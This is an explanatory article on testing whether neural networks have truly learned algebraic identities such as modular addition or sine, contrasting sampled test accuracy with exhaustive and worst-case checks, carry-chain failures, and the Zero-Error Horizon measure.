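# Testing whether a neural network has learned an algebraic identity or only matches it on sampled inputs

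## What an identity claims and what a test set checks

An algebraic identity is an equation that is true for every value of its variables, such as the commutative law a + b = b + a or sin²x + cos²x = 1. A neural network is a function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Researchers like to train small networks on arithmetic because they know the right answer for every input. They often want to say that the network has learned the rule, but their evidence is usually a score on a list of examples.

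The training set is the examples used to set a network's weights. A test set is a list of further examples held back from training, and accuracy is the share of them that the network gets right. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on addition modulo 100, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 100. They used 8,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs of numbers for training and the other 2,000 for testing. Addition modulo 100 is the target function, the function the network should compute. The network's accuracy on the 2,000 test pairs is its sampled accuracy. Universal correctness would mean a right answer on all 10,000 pairs.

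### Identities and their domains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algebra* (2007) distinguishes identities, which hold for all applicable values of their variables, from constraints, which hold for only some values and so pick those values out. The equation x² + y² = 1 is a constraint because it holds only for points on the unit circle. Substituting cos t for x and sin t for y turns it into an identity in t.

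An identity can look much like an equation that holds only for some values. Illustrative Mathematics' classroom exercise *All, Some, or None?* includes the equations (3 + 5)a = 5a + 3a and 5a + 3 = 3a + 5. Both give 8 = 8 at a = 1. The first is an identity, but the second gives 13 = 11 at a = 2, and its only solution is a = 1.

An identity such as a + b = b + a is a claim that the equation holds *for every a and b in D*, where D is the domain. The claim is incomplete without D. For example, a + a = 0 is an identity modulo 2, but it fails for every nonzero residue modulo 113.

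The two recurring examples are addition modulo a prime p and the sine and cosine functions. In modular addition, the inputs are pairs of residues from 0 to p − 1. For p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs, so the commutative law, a + b = b + a, stands for a finite list of equations (6,328, leaving out repetitions and the cases a = b). The associative law, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), covers 1,442,897 triples. Sine and cosine satisfy identities such as sin²x + cos²x = 1 and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Their domain is the real line or an interval of it, so nobody can list all the equations.

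### One failure against many successes

A single counterexample, an input at which the equation fails, refutes an identity. A finite list of inputs at which the equation holds proves the identity only if the list covers the whole domain, or if something else known about the function implies that the equation also holds at the remaining inputs.

Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that they all matter because nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to perform. His talk *On the reliability of programs* gives another reason, which applies directly to algebra. Programmers reason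 about "the product" of two variables without looking at the values, which is justified only if the circuit gets every product right.

Tests can sometimes prove a general claim. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out that one can test every input when there are finitely many. One can also prove that the inputs in each class either all pass or all fail, and then test one from each class. The modulo-100 experiment is an example of the finite case. Its training and test pairs together make up the whole domain, so a network with no errors on either list is correct on every input.

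The same asymmetry appears in Karl Popper's philosophy of science. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, he held that universal statements such as "all swans are white" cannot be conclusively verified. The parallel with networks is only partial, because a trained network is a fixed formula with known weights, so a proof about all of its outputs is at least conceivable, unlike a proof about all swans. Dijkstra argued that if one treats a circuit or program as a black box, one can only sample its behavior, so one has to look at its structure.

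### A function that agrees with sine at every test point

Suppose that a test of a would-be sine network uses the points x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Now take any nonzero constant c and consider the function

f(x) = sin x + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ).

Let f(x) = sin x + c(x − x₁)…(x − xₙ), where x₁, …, xₙ are the test points and c is a nonzero constant. At each test point one of the factors is zero, so f equals sine there, but f is wrong at every other real number. With test points 0, π/2 and π and c = 1, for example, f(π/4) is about 2.16, whereas sin(π/4) is about 0.71. The error at an untested point z can be any size, because choosing c = (v − sin z) / ((z − x₁)…(z − xₙ)) makes f(z) equal to any wrong value v. The same construction works for any finite number of test points, since adding more only raises the degree of the polynomial.

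The same function passes a test of the Pythagorean identity when paired with an exact cosine, because f(x)² + cos²x equals 1 at every test point. At other points, the sum equals 1 only where f(x) = −sin x.

If we change entries in the addition table modulo 113 that are outside the test set, the resulting function still passes the test. The table has 12,769 entries, so if the test set covers k of them, 113^(12,769 − k) different functions pass, only one of which is addition.

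Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, also start from the fact that a function can take arbitrary values between the sampled points, so samples alone do not determine it. They note that m samples do determine a polynomial in one variable if its degree is known to be less than m. The polynomial added to sine above has degree n, and no nonzero polynomial of lower degree vanishes at n points. So if we knew that the network's error was a polynomial of degree below n, n correct answers would prove that the network computes sine.

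Training may never produce such a contrived function, but the test score doesn't support that assumption, so somebody has to state it and defend it. Even ordinary networks can go wrong away from the tested inputs. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers on sine over the interval from −π to π. Sine's degree-9 Taylor polynomial stays within 0.007 of it on that interval, but at 3π sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. The trained network's average error, relative to the average size of sine, was 0.3% inside the interval and 155.9% between π and 3π. It didn't follow the polynomial there either, since its error against the polynomial was 100.6%. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs in place of x kept to 0.3% in both regions, but the researchers had supplied the periodicity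 through those inputs.

Whether the 155.9% counts against the first network depends on the domain claimed for it. It doesn't contradict the claim that the network approximates sine between −π and π. The broader claim that the network has learned sine isn't definite until it specifies a domain.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Let t be the target function, f the network and D the domain. A loss ℓ(f(x), t(x)) measures the error at one input and is zero when the answer is right. If μ is a probability distribution over D, the expected loss is

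L(f, μ) = E[ ℓ(f(x), t(x)) ], with x drawn from μ.

A test set of n inputs drawn from μ gives an estimate of this number, the empirical loss:

(1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), t(x₁)) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), t(xₙ)) ].

The worst-case loss has no distribution in it:

W(f) = sup { ℓ(f(x), t(x)) : x in D }.

Here sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that the loss never exceeds on D. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) define both standards in a form that also allows a question to have several right answers. They argue that systems meant to reason should aim to be correct on all inputs. They also observe that W(f) is the largest expected loss over all possible distributions of inputs, because an average can't exceed the supremum, and a distribution can put all its weight on an input where the loss is arbitrarily close to the supremum. A guarantee for every input is therefore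 equivalent to a guarantee for every distribution that a tester might pick.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Expected loss is then the error rate, and worst-case loss is 1 if there is any counterexample and 0 otherwise. A network that gets one of the 12,769 pairs wrong has an expected loss of less than 0.0001 when all pairs are equally likely, but a worst-case loss of 1.

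For real-valued outputs, the usual loss is the absolute error, which makes W(f) the uniform error. Berner and colleagues trained a network to fit log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) on 1,000 points from the interval [0, 1]. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much.

The doctored sine function f has zero empirical loss on the test points but infinite uniform error on the whole real line, because the polynomial is unbounded. On a bounded interval, making c small enough keeps the error small throughout, even though f is still wrong almost everywhere. Exact equality is too strict a requirement for a machine that rounds its numbers, so on a continuous domain the sensible universal claim is that the uniform error stays below some stated ε.

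### Three claims about a trained network

"The network has learned the identity" can mean any of the following.

- **A.** The network equals the target function on the whole domain: f(x) = t(x) for every x in D.
- **B.** The network's outputs satisfy a given identity on the whole domain, for example f(a, b) = f(b, a) for every a and b.
- **C.** The network computes its answers by means of the rule.

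If an identity is true of the target t, claim A implies claim B, because f can replace t throughout the equation. The implication still holds approximately when f has small errors. For example, if a network's two outputs stay within ε of sin x and cos x, the sum of their squares stays within 2√2·ε + 2ε² of 1.

B does not imply A, because a network can satisfy an identity without computing the intended function. A network that answers 0 to every pair is commutative, and so is one that multiplies when it should add. The functions sin 2x and cos 2x satisfy both the Pythagorean identity and the addition formula, but they are not sin x and cos x. Most identities have many such solutions. Kvinge and colleagues saw this in training when they measured the consistency rate, the share of test pairs on which f(a, b) = f(b, a), whether or not the answer was right. The rate was high in the first few passes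 through the training data because the networks were giving the same wrong answer to nearly everything. Commutativity is a very incomplete specification of addition, so the caution in the newsletter essay on Dijkstra's remark applies here: a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be incomplete.

C is a claim about how the network computes its outputs. Two networks can give the same output on every input but compute it differently, so input-output tests alone can't establish C. Kvinge and colleagues note that a look-up table with perfect accuracy would also get a perfect consistency score. On a finite domain, a complete and correct table satisfies A, and therefore B, by retrieving stored answers.

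Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, distinguishes the function a network computes from the mechanism that computes it. Gray trained small transformers to predict a row of bits in which each new bit is the sum modulo 2 of the old bit and its two neighbours. The networks never received the answer for one of the eight possible three-bit patterns, except through its effect on later rows, but some still got it right. For two networks with a perfect score on the missing pattern, Gray fitted a polynomial in the three bits and found the interaction terms that addition modulo 2 requires. Gray concludes that the networks compute this function, but does not claim to have found the only circuit that could do it, since many circuits compute the same function.

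In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) take a position much closer to C. They call a computation exact only if its structure is equivalent to that of the process behind the data, and they say a fitted network can be highly accurate without meeting this condition. This is a fair warning against inferring universal correctness from a test score. As a definition, however, it makes correctness depend on a judgment about structure, which A does not require. One can check a table of 12,769 sums for errors without deciding whether the table is structurally equivalent to addition.

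A good score is also weak evidence for C because wrong procedures can get respectable scores. *Learning to Execute* (2014), on recurrent networks that predict the output of short programs, describes two ways of adding without the addition algorithm. One is to add digit by digit and ignore the carries. The other is to memorise all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers and split longer numbers into two-digit blocks. For four-digit numbers with random digits, ignoring the carries gives the right total about 17% of the time, if the leftmost column may have a two-digit sum. The block method is right 50.5% of the time. Both methods get 0050 + 0050 wrong.

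## What a random test set can show

Ten random sums will almost always expose either of these faulty procedures. Even the block method, which gets about half of all four-digit sums right, would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tests. Rarer errors take longer tests to find.

### The bound from an error-free test

Suppose a network gives wrong answers on a share e of the domain, and a tester draws n inputs independently, with every input equally likely. Each draw lands on a correct answer with probability 1 − e, so the chance of seeing no error at all is

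(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a network has error rate e, the probability that it makes no errors on n independently sampled inputs is (1 − e)^n. This equals 0.05 when e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true error rate were above 3/n, a test of n inputs would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. When a test produces no errors, statisticians call 3/n the approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. This doesn't mean that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on how plausible different error rates were before the test.

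For a perfect score on 10,000 random pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, the limit on the error rate is 0.03%. There are 10²⁰ such pairs, so an adder at the limit would get about 3 × 10¹⁶ of them wrong and still have a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. Making the test ten times longer lowers the limit only tenfold. Lowering it to a single wrong pair would take 3 × 10²⁰ random tests, three times as many as there are pairs.

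A similar calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, applies when a test finds errors. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports these intervals for 46 small transformers, each tested on a million questions. The paper describes a network as 99.999% accurate if it got fewer than ten questions wrong, as 29 of the 46 did. With nine errors in a million, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 16 per million, so the true accuracy could be slightly below 99.999%.

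The bound assumes that the test inputs were not used to train or select the network. It also applies only to the distribution they were drawn from. If another distribution gives some inputs up to C times as much weight, the error rate under it could be up to C times as high. For example, when two numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999,999,999, the chance that both are below 100,000 is one in 10¹⁰. For someone who adds only such small numbers, C is 10¹⁰ and the bound is useless. A network that got all of those small sums wrong and every other sum right would have a 99.9999% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random pairs.

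### Carries that random sums rarely contain

In column addition, a column whose digits add up to 10 or more produces a carry. A column whose digits add up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the right. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to 9.

In a full carry chain, the last column produces a carry and the other nine pass it on, as in 5555555555 + 4444444445 = 10000000000. The probability of this in a random pair is 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. There are 45 billion such pairs, but a test of 10,000 random pairs has only about one chance in 220,000 of including any of them. A 95% chance of including at least one would take about 6.7 billion random pairs.

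Shorter carry chains are more common. The table assumes a network that fails exactly when a carry has to cross at least a given number of columns whose digits sum to 9.

| Columns of 9 crossed | Share of random pairs | Expected errors in 10,000 tests | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.315% | 31.5 | practically zero |
| 4 or more | 0.027% | 2.7 | 7% |
| 5 or more | 0.00225% | 0.225 | 80% |
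| 6 or more | 0.00018% | 0.018 | 98% |
| all 9 | 0.000000045% | 0.0000045 | over 99.999% |

A random test of this size is therefore good evidence about chains across three columns and almost no evidence about chains across six.

A random test can also miss rare errors on a small domain. If one of the 12,769 entries in an addition table modulo 113 is wrong, a test of 1,000 distinct random pairs misses it with probability 1 − 1,000/12,769, or about 92%. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the tester would have to check 95% of the table.

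### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU, an early network for learning algorithms, repeats the same few operations, more times for longer inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it to add binary numbers of up to 20 bits. It got every bit right on every random sum tested, at lengths of 20, 25, 100, 200 and 2,000 bits. A standard recurrent network with attention fell to 73% at 25 bits and 0% at 100. The best of 729 runs of another design, with an added memory stack, scored 88% at 100 bits and 0% at 200. The Neural GPU results also came from a search over 729 training runs, of which usually only a few worked without error at 2,000 bits.

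Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained new networks of this kind and tested them on both random and structured inputs. Their addition networks got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond the training data, with a 100-digit answer counted as wrong if any digit was wrong. But they typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places in binary, and in decimal, most became unreliable beyond six places.

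Random tests had little chance of revealing this, even with very long numbers. In binary, a column passes on a carry if exactly one of its two bits is 1, which happens half the time. Only about one in 2,100 sums of two random 2,000-bit numbers has a carry that crosses 20 or more such columns.

Price and colleagues then trained a decimal adder from 1,121 different random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, it was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best network reached 112. These results show that a network can score almost perfectly on random sums and still fail on long carries. They don't prove that the 2015 networks failed this way, because some of those may have been among the rare networks that handle long carries well.

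A network with less than 1% error on random 100-digit multiplications could still fail on simple ones. It multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but got the wrong answer when 99 zeros preceded each 2. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Averaging several networks could remove these failures because they differed from one trained network to another, but all of the networks failed on long carries.

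### AdderBoard

Accuracy on random sums has long been the usual measure for networks trained to add. In 2014, *Learning to Execute* reported 99% accuracy at adding two 9-digit numbers as a notable success of its training method. In AdderBoard, a public contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos started in 2026, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out random pairs. The checking program also runs ten edge cases, including the longest carry chains.

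The contest began with two AI coding agents, which produced trained networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest trained network on the leaderboard had 62 parameters. The smallest in a separate category, where entrants set the parameters by hand, had 10. Both scored 100%. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right.

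These totals depend on each contest's counting rules. AdderBoard excludes fixed position codes, the numbers that mark each digit's position. A similar contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, includes parameters that stay frozen during training.

According to Papailiopoulos, a hand-built network shows that an architecture can represent addition, and a trained one shows that a general learning method can find a solution. The test score doesn't establish either conclusion if "addition" means adding every pair correctly. A network that scores 99%, the threshold, may be wrong on 10¹⁸ pairs, and one 95-parameter entry qualified with 99.03%. A perfect score on the random pairs lowers the limit to 3 × 10¹⁶, but only if the entrant didn't use the test pairs to train or select the network. The pairs come from a published program with a fixed random seed, so anyone can generate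 them in advance. A new seed for each entry would prevent this.

For a hand-built network, the designer may be able to explain why the weights work for every pair of inputs. That explanation would be much stronger evidence than the test score, but it would also have to cover the computer's rounding. One 36-parameter entry weights successive columns by powers of ten and runs in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In single precision, which keeps about seven, the same weights might well fail on long carries, and a test of 10,000 random pairs would almost never include a long carry.

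A network can also pass a 99% threshold with a design that is known to fail on some inputs. In February 2026, Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, sketched a network that computes each digit from its own column and the two columns to the right. Liu estimated its accuracy at 99.5%, because it would fail only on three consecutive carries, and admitted to "somewhat hacking the 99% target". The figure appears to be the accuracy per digit. In about 3.6% of random pairs, a carry crosses two or more columns whose digits sum to 9, so the network would get only about 96.4% of whole sums right and miss the threshold. If it also used a third column to the right, it would get 99.7% of sums right and pass, but it would still fail whenever a carry crossed three or more such columns.

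### Tests that target likely failures

The usual remedy is a stratified test set, which divides the domain into classes and takes a fixed number of inputs from each. Full carry chains are easy to generate by picking the last digits of the two numbers from the 45 pairs that produce a carry and the other digits from the 10 pairs that add up to 9. If a network gets 1,000 of these right out of 1,000, the 95% upper limit on its error rate within that class is 0.3%. A uniform test would need trillions of pairs to include as many.

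Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, used such a test on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small language models from 2023 and 2024. On ordinary sums of two three-digit numbers, the models got the first digit of the answer right 94.6% to 98% of the time. The researchers then wrote five sets of 100 sums, each with a different carry pattern. The models did well on three sets but struggled on the two in which the middle digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the last column produces a carry.

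They suggest that the models look only one column ahead and guess when that column adds up to 9. They calculate that this method would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, which is close to the measured scores. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, with a probability of 0.1, so guessing at random there would give 95%. Both figures roughly fit the measured scores, and the results by carry pattern are better evidence for the explanation.

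Sorting the errors from an ordinary test can suggest which classes to use. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) did this for networks adding 20-digit numbers and found that almost all the failures involved at least three carries, two of them consecutive. An adversarial test set consists of inputs that a person or a search program picked because the network seemed likely to fail on them. A single failure is still a counterexample. But if the network gets every item right, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the items are not a random sample of the domain.

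Researchers often add the failures they find to the training data. The one-layer network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) could handle simple carries but not cascading ones. Quirke and colleagues report that it was 99% accurate but answered 555 + 446 with 0901. They added many long carries to the training data for their own networks, and most of these networks met their standard of fewer than ten errors in a million. Zarechnev also gave long carries extra weight. But training on hard cases may only move the point of failure. When Price and colleagues included long carries in 20-digit training examples, the network usually handled carries of length 20 but still failed at length 30.

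A stratified test protects only against the kinds of failure its author thought of. Sorting products by the number of carries would not have singled out the Neural GPU's trouble with 2 × 2, which has no carries.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) includes a second test because of the Neural GPU's failures. Its networks learn to add by imitating the written steps of the school method. The first test uses ten random pairs of a given length, and the second adds every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 777 and 444. All nine training runs for binary addition passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but only five passed the structured one. An error-free result on only ten random pairs is consistent with an error rate of up to 26% at that length.

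The structured test caught failures that the random one missed, but it contains no long carry chains of the kind calculated above. When both numbers repeat a single digit, every column has the same sum. If that sum is 9 (or 1 in binary), no column produces a carry for the others to pass on. If the sum is larger, every column produces its own carry. An adder that loses any carry after it passes through six columns summing to 9 would therefore pass all 100 decimal repeated-digit tests, and very probably the ten random ones too.

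## Checking every input in a finite domain

Testing every input catches even the failures that nobody thought to look for, and it takes little compute for addition modulo a fixed number. When the modulus is 113, a tester runs the network on all 12,769 pairs and compares each answer with the correct sum. This either produces a list of counterexamples or proves that there are none, without assuming anything about how the network works.

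The same run also provides the answers needed to check identities such as the associative law. If all the answers are right, the law needs no separate test. If some are wrong, the tester can check the law on each triple by looking up the stored answers.

Strictly, the proof covers only the network as it ran on one machine. The network gives each of the 113 residues a score and answers with the highest-scoring one. Another machine may round the scores differently and so change the answer. To check for this, the tester can record the smallest gap, over all input pairs, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. If this gap is much larger than any rounding difference, the result holds on other machines too.

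### What held-out pairs measure

Small tables of this kind became popular with researchers because of grokking, or delayed generalization, which Power and colleagues described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97. The networks soon got almost all the training pairs right, while their accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low. Much later, in one case after about a thousand times as many training steps, accuracy on the held-out pairs also rose to nearly 100%.

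As in the modulo-100 experiment, the held-out pairs are all the pairs in the domain that were not used for training. The score on them measures how well the network generalizes from the entries it was trained on to the others. Universal correctness requires the right output on every pair, regardless of which pairs were in the training set.

Suppose a network is trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the possible input pairs and learns them all. If it guesses at random on the other 8,938 pairs, it will get about 79 of them right. If it scores 99.9% on them, it has clearly generalized, but it still gets about nine pairs wrong, so it does not compute addition modulo 113.

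### One modulus or every modulus

A complete check modulo 113 provides no evidence about other moduli. Kvinge and colleagues, for example, gave each network one input symbol for every element of a single group (a set with an operation that obeys rules like those of addition). Their transformer for addition modulo 100 has 100 such symbols, plus one for the equals sign. It has no symbol for the number 100 or for the modulus, so we cannot test it on sums modulo 101. They trained separate networks for seven moduli between 64 and 512.

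The symbols also carry no information about the numbers they stand for. The symbol for 57 is no more similar to the symbol for 56 than to any other, so a network can learn what 57 means only from training examples that contain it. When Kvinge and colleagues removed every example with a given element g from training, no network could reliably answer even g + 0, although a person who knows the rule for adding zero can apply it to an unfamiliar number. The networks did give matching answers to g + h and h + g more often than if they had guessed each independently, but this agreement dropped early in training and never recovered.

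Testing the claim that a network has learned modular arithmetic therefore requires a domain that includes the modulus. If the network takes the modulus as a third input, checking all moduli from 2 to 113 takes 487,368 runs of the network, which is still easy. If the modulus has no upper limit, the domain is infinite and cannot be checked exhaustively. Training a new network for each modulus gives evidence about how reliably the training method produces correct adders, not about whether a single network has learned modular arithmetic.

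### The Zero-Error Horizon

When the domain has no upper limit, a tester can still start with the smallest problems and continue until the first error. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, turned this into a measure for language models. Sato fixes a model, a type of problem and the exact wording of the prompt. Let Bₙ be the set of problems of size n, and let

Tₙ = B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ

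be the set of all problems up to that size. Each set Tₙ contains the one before it. If C is the set of problems that the model answers correctly, the Zero-Error Horizon is

max { n : Tₙ ⊆ C }.

A horizon of n means that the model is right on every problem up to size n and wrong on at least one of size n + 1. Sato calls a problem of size n + 1 that the model gets wrong a limiter. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors, and for strings it is the length.

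In January 2026, Sato published these results for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The number of problems within each horizon follows from the definition.

| Task | Horizon | Problems within it | Error at the next size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (correct: 10,414) |
| Whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s | 4 | 30 | "Odd" for 11000 |
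| Whether parentheses balance | 10 | 2,046 | "Yes" for an unbalanced string of 11 |
| Fewest colors for a graph, with linked nodes colored differently | 4 | at most 75 | 3 for a five-node graph that needs 2 |

Rerunning 127 × 82 is enough to confirm that the multiplication horizon is at most 126, but confirming that it is at least 126 requires running all 15,876 products.

The model had no calculator or other tool in these tests, and it probably had no chance to work through the problems. The definition requires greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the setting that controls randomness in this choice works only when reasoning effort is "none", which is also the default. With reasoning switched on in the web interface, GPT-5.2 still often misjudged one of the strings of parentheses.

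Sato points out that a model with a calculator might have an infinite horizon for multiplication, although it could still fail to call the calculator or mishandle the result. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how much tools help on tasks where a model has to track a changing state. On one test, twelve models scored 17% to 42% by written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with tools. Yiu's "horizon", the depth at which accuracy without tools falls to 50%, is a much looser standard than Sato's.

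The table covers only GPT-5.2 without tools. OpenAI has released several models since, and no one seems to have published Zero-Error Horizons for later models, so the table can't be used to judge what current models can do.

### Horizon and accuracy

Sato also tested multiplication in Qwen2.5, a family of open models that differ mainly in their number of parameters. Accuracy is the share of correct answers over all 9,801 products of two whole numbers from 1 to 99. The last column gives the lowest and highest horizons across five wordings of the prompt.

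| Parameters | Horizon | Accuracy | Wrong products | Range over five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% | 4,412 | 0–10 |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% | 2,360 | 10–20 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 79.3% | 2,032 | 9–15 |
| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% | 668 | 21–22 |
| 14 billion | 26 | 97.1% | 287 | 26–43 |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% | 140 | 33–46 |
| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% | 141 | 40–45 |

The two largest models have practically the same accuracy, but their horizons are 33 and 42 because their errors fall in different places. If the 72-billion-parameter model's 141 errors were scattered at random over the table, its horizon would typically be about 6. A horizon of 42 means its errors are concentrated among larger numbers.

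Sato takes this as a sign that the larger models calculate, because gaps in memorized facts would appear among small numbers too. The individual errors also fit this reading. The smallest model answers 1 × 1 with 2, and the next one answers 1 × 21 with 42. The 32-billion-parameter model first fails at 34 × 29, where its answer of 1,006 is off by exactly 20, as if it had made a carrying mistake. The share of wrong answers that are off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rises from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. This rise is suggestive, but 58% is already a large share for a model that is supposed to rely on memory.

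Accuracy depends on the range the tester chooses. The models with 7 and 72 billion parameters are both perfect up to 20 × 20, but up to 99 × 99 the smaller one makes nearly five times as many errors. The horizon avoids this choice, but it depends entirely on the first error. A single error at size 10 lowers a model's horizon from 100 to 9. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in an alarm, but it makes the horizon a poor way to rank models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has a longer horizon than the 3-billion-parameter model, despite making more errors.

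A more serious limit on what the check proves is that its result depends on the prompt. The smallest model fails at 1 × 1 with one wording and gets every product up to 10 × 10 right with another. The 14-billion-parameter model's result ranges from 26 to 43, depending on the wording. Sato sensibly suggests using several prompts and taking the lowest result where safety matters, but five wordings are only a sample of the ways to ask for a product, so the check covers all the numbers in the domain but not all the prompts.

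### The cost of a horizon

To speed up the check, Sato gives the model the whole correct equation and tests whether each digit of the answer is the model's most likely next choice. This takes one pass through the network, whereas generating the answer takes one pass per digit. Reusing the computation for parts that many problems share saves more time. Together, these methods made the search for a horizon up to about eleven times faster. The fastest version checked all 9,801 products for the 7-billion-parameter model in 11 seconds on one graphics card.

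Changing the order of calculation also altered the verdict on fewer than 1% of the products, but it did not change the horizons. Sato warns that in safety-critical uses, the model must run with the same arithmetic as in the check.

A tenfold speedup extends exhaustive checking only modestly. The number of products grows with the square of the largest factor, so the largest factor that can be checked increases by a factor of about 3.2. For strings of 0s and 1s, each extra character doubles the work, so the same speedup allows about three more characters. As a model improves, the tester has to run more problems before finding an error. Sato concludes that a fundamental solution will probably need mathematical and formal methods.

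Some researchers sample domains that they could check in full. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested multiplication in five small models, including some newer than Sato's. They ran every product of two two-digit numbers, but they called the 81,000 products of a two-digit and a three-digit number intractable and sampled 3,000. Sato's basic method could check all 81,000 on a model of similar size in about a minute. Bolton and colleagues needed the wrong answers themselves, which take longer to generate, but 81,000 products would still be manageable.

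Their "exhaustive" set also includes each pair of factors in only one order. It contains 810 products of a one-digit and a two-digit number (9 × 90). A model that is right on 7 × 34 may be wrong on 34 × 7. The omission hardly matters for their results, because the models were far from perfect. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of the fully enumerated products right.

### Answers that vary between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. "Correct on every input" then needs a new definition. Let q(x) be the probability of a correct answer at input x. The natural universal claim is

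q(x) ≥ 1 − δ for every x in D,

where δ is the failure rate that the user will tolerate at any single input.

Accuracy is the average of q(x), so two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One model might have a 97% chance of being right on each input, while another is always right on 97% of the inputs and always wrong on the rest. If each input gets four independent tries, the first model answers all four correctly on about 88.5% of the inputs and the second on 97%. A user can't fully rely on the first model for any input, but can rely on the second for 97% of them if the user can find out which ones.

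When a model samples its answers randomly, even a complete run through a finite domain is only a statistical test. Suppose a tester tries each of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113 independently 299 times, for a total of 3.8 million runs, and sees no errors. If any pair had a failure rate above 1%, the chance of this result would be below 5%. No number of runs could show that the failure rate is exactly zero. If the tester can read the model's probabilities directly, they can calculate the chance of a specific short answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. This becomes impractical when the model first writes a long chain of reasoning, because the calculation would have to cover every chain it might write.

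Changes in prompt wording are a separate source of variation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is consistency across repeated runs of the same prompt, from perturbation stability, which is consistency across versions of a prompt that differ in seemingly irrelevant details. Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness but not sensitivity to wording.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested both. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy. They form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When the scoring required consistent success across repeated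 tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the highest score was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of such a drop is arithmetic, since a model with a steady 97% chance of success on each try has only an 88.5% chance of succeeding on all four. The lower figure is still the relevant one for somebody who needs the answer to be right every time. But four correct answers to a question don't guarantee that the model will always get it right, since a model that fails the question 10% of the time still has a 66% chance of answering correctly four times in a row.

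These scores also don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam provides little evidence about arithmetic, because only 12 of its questions are in the basic calculation category. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

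### How far enumeration can go

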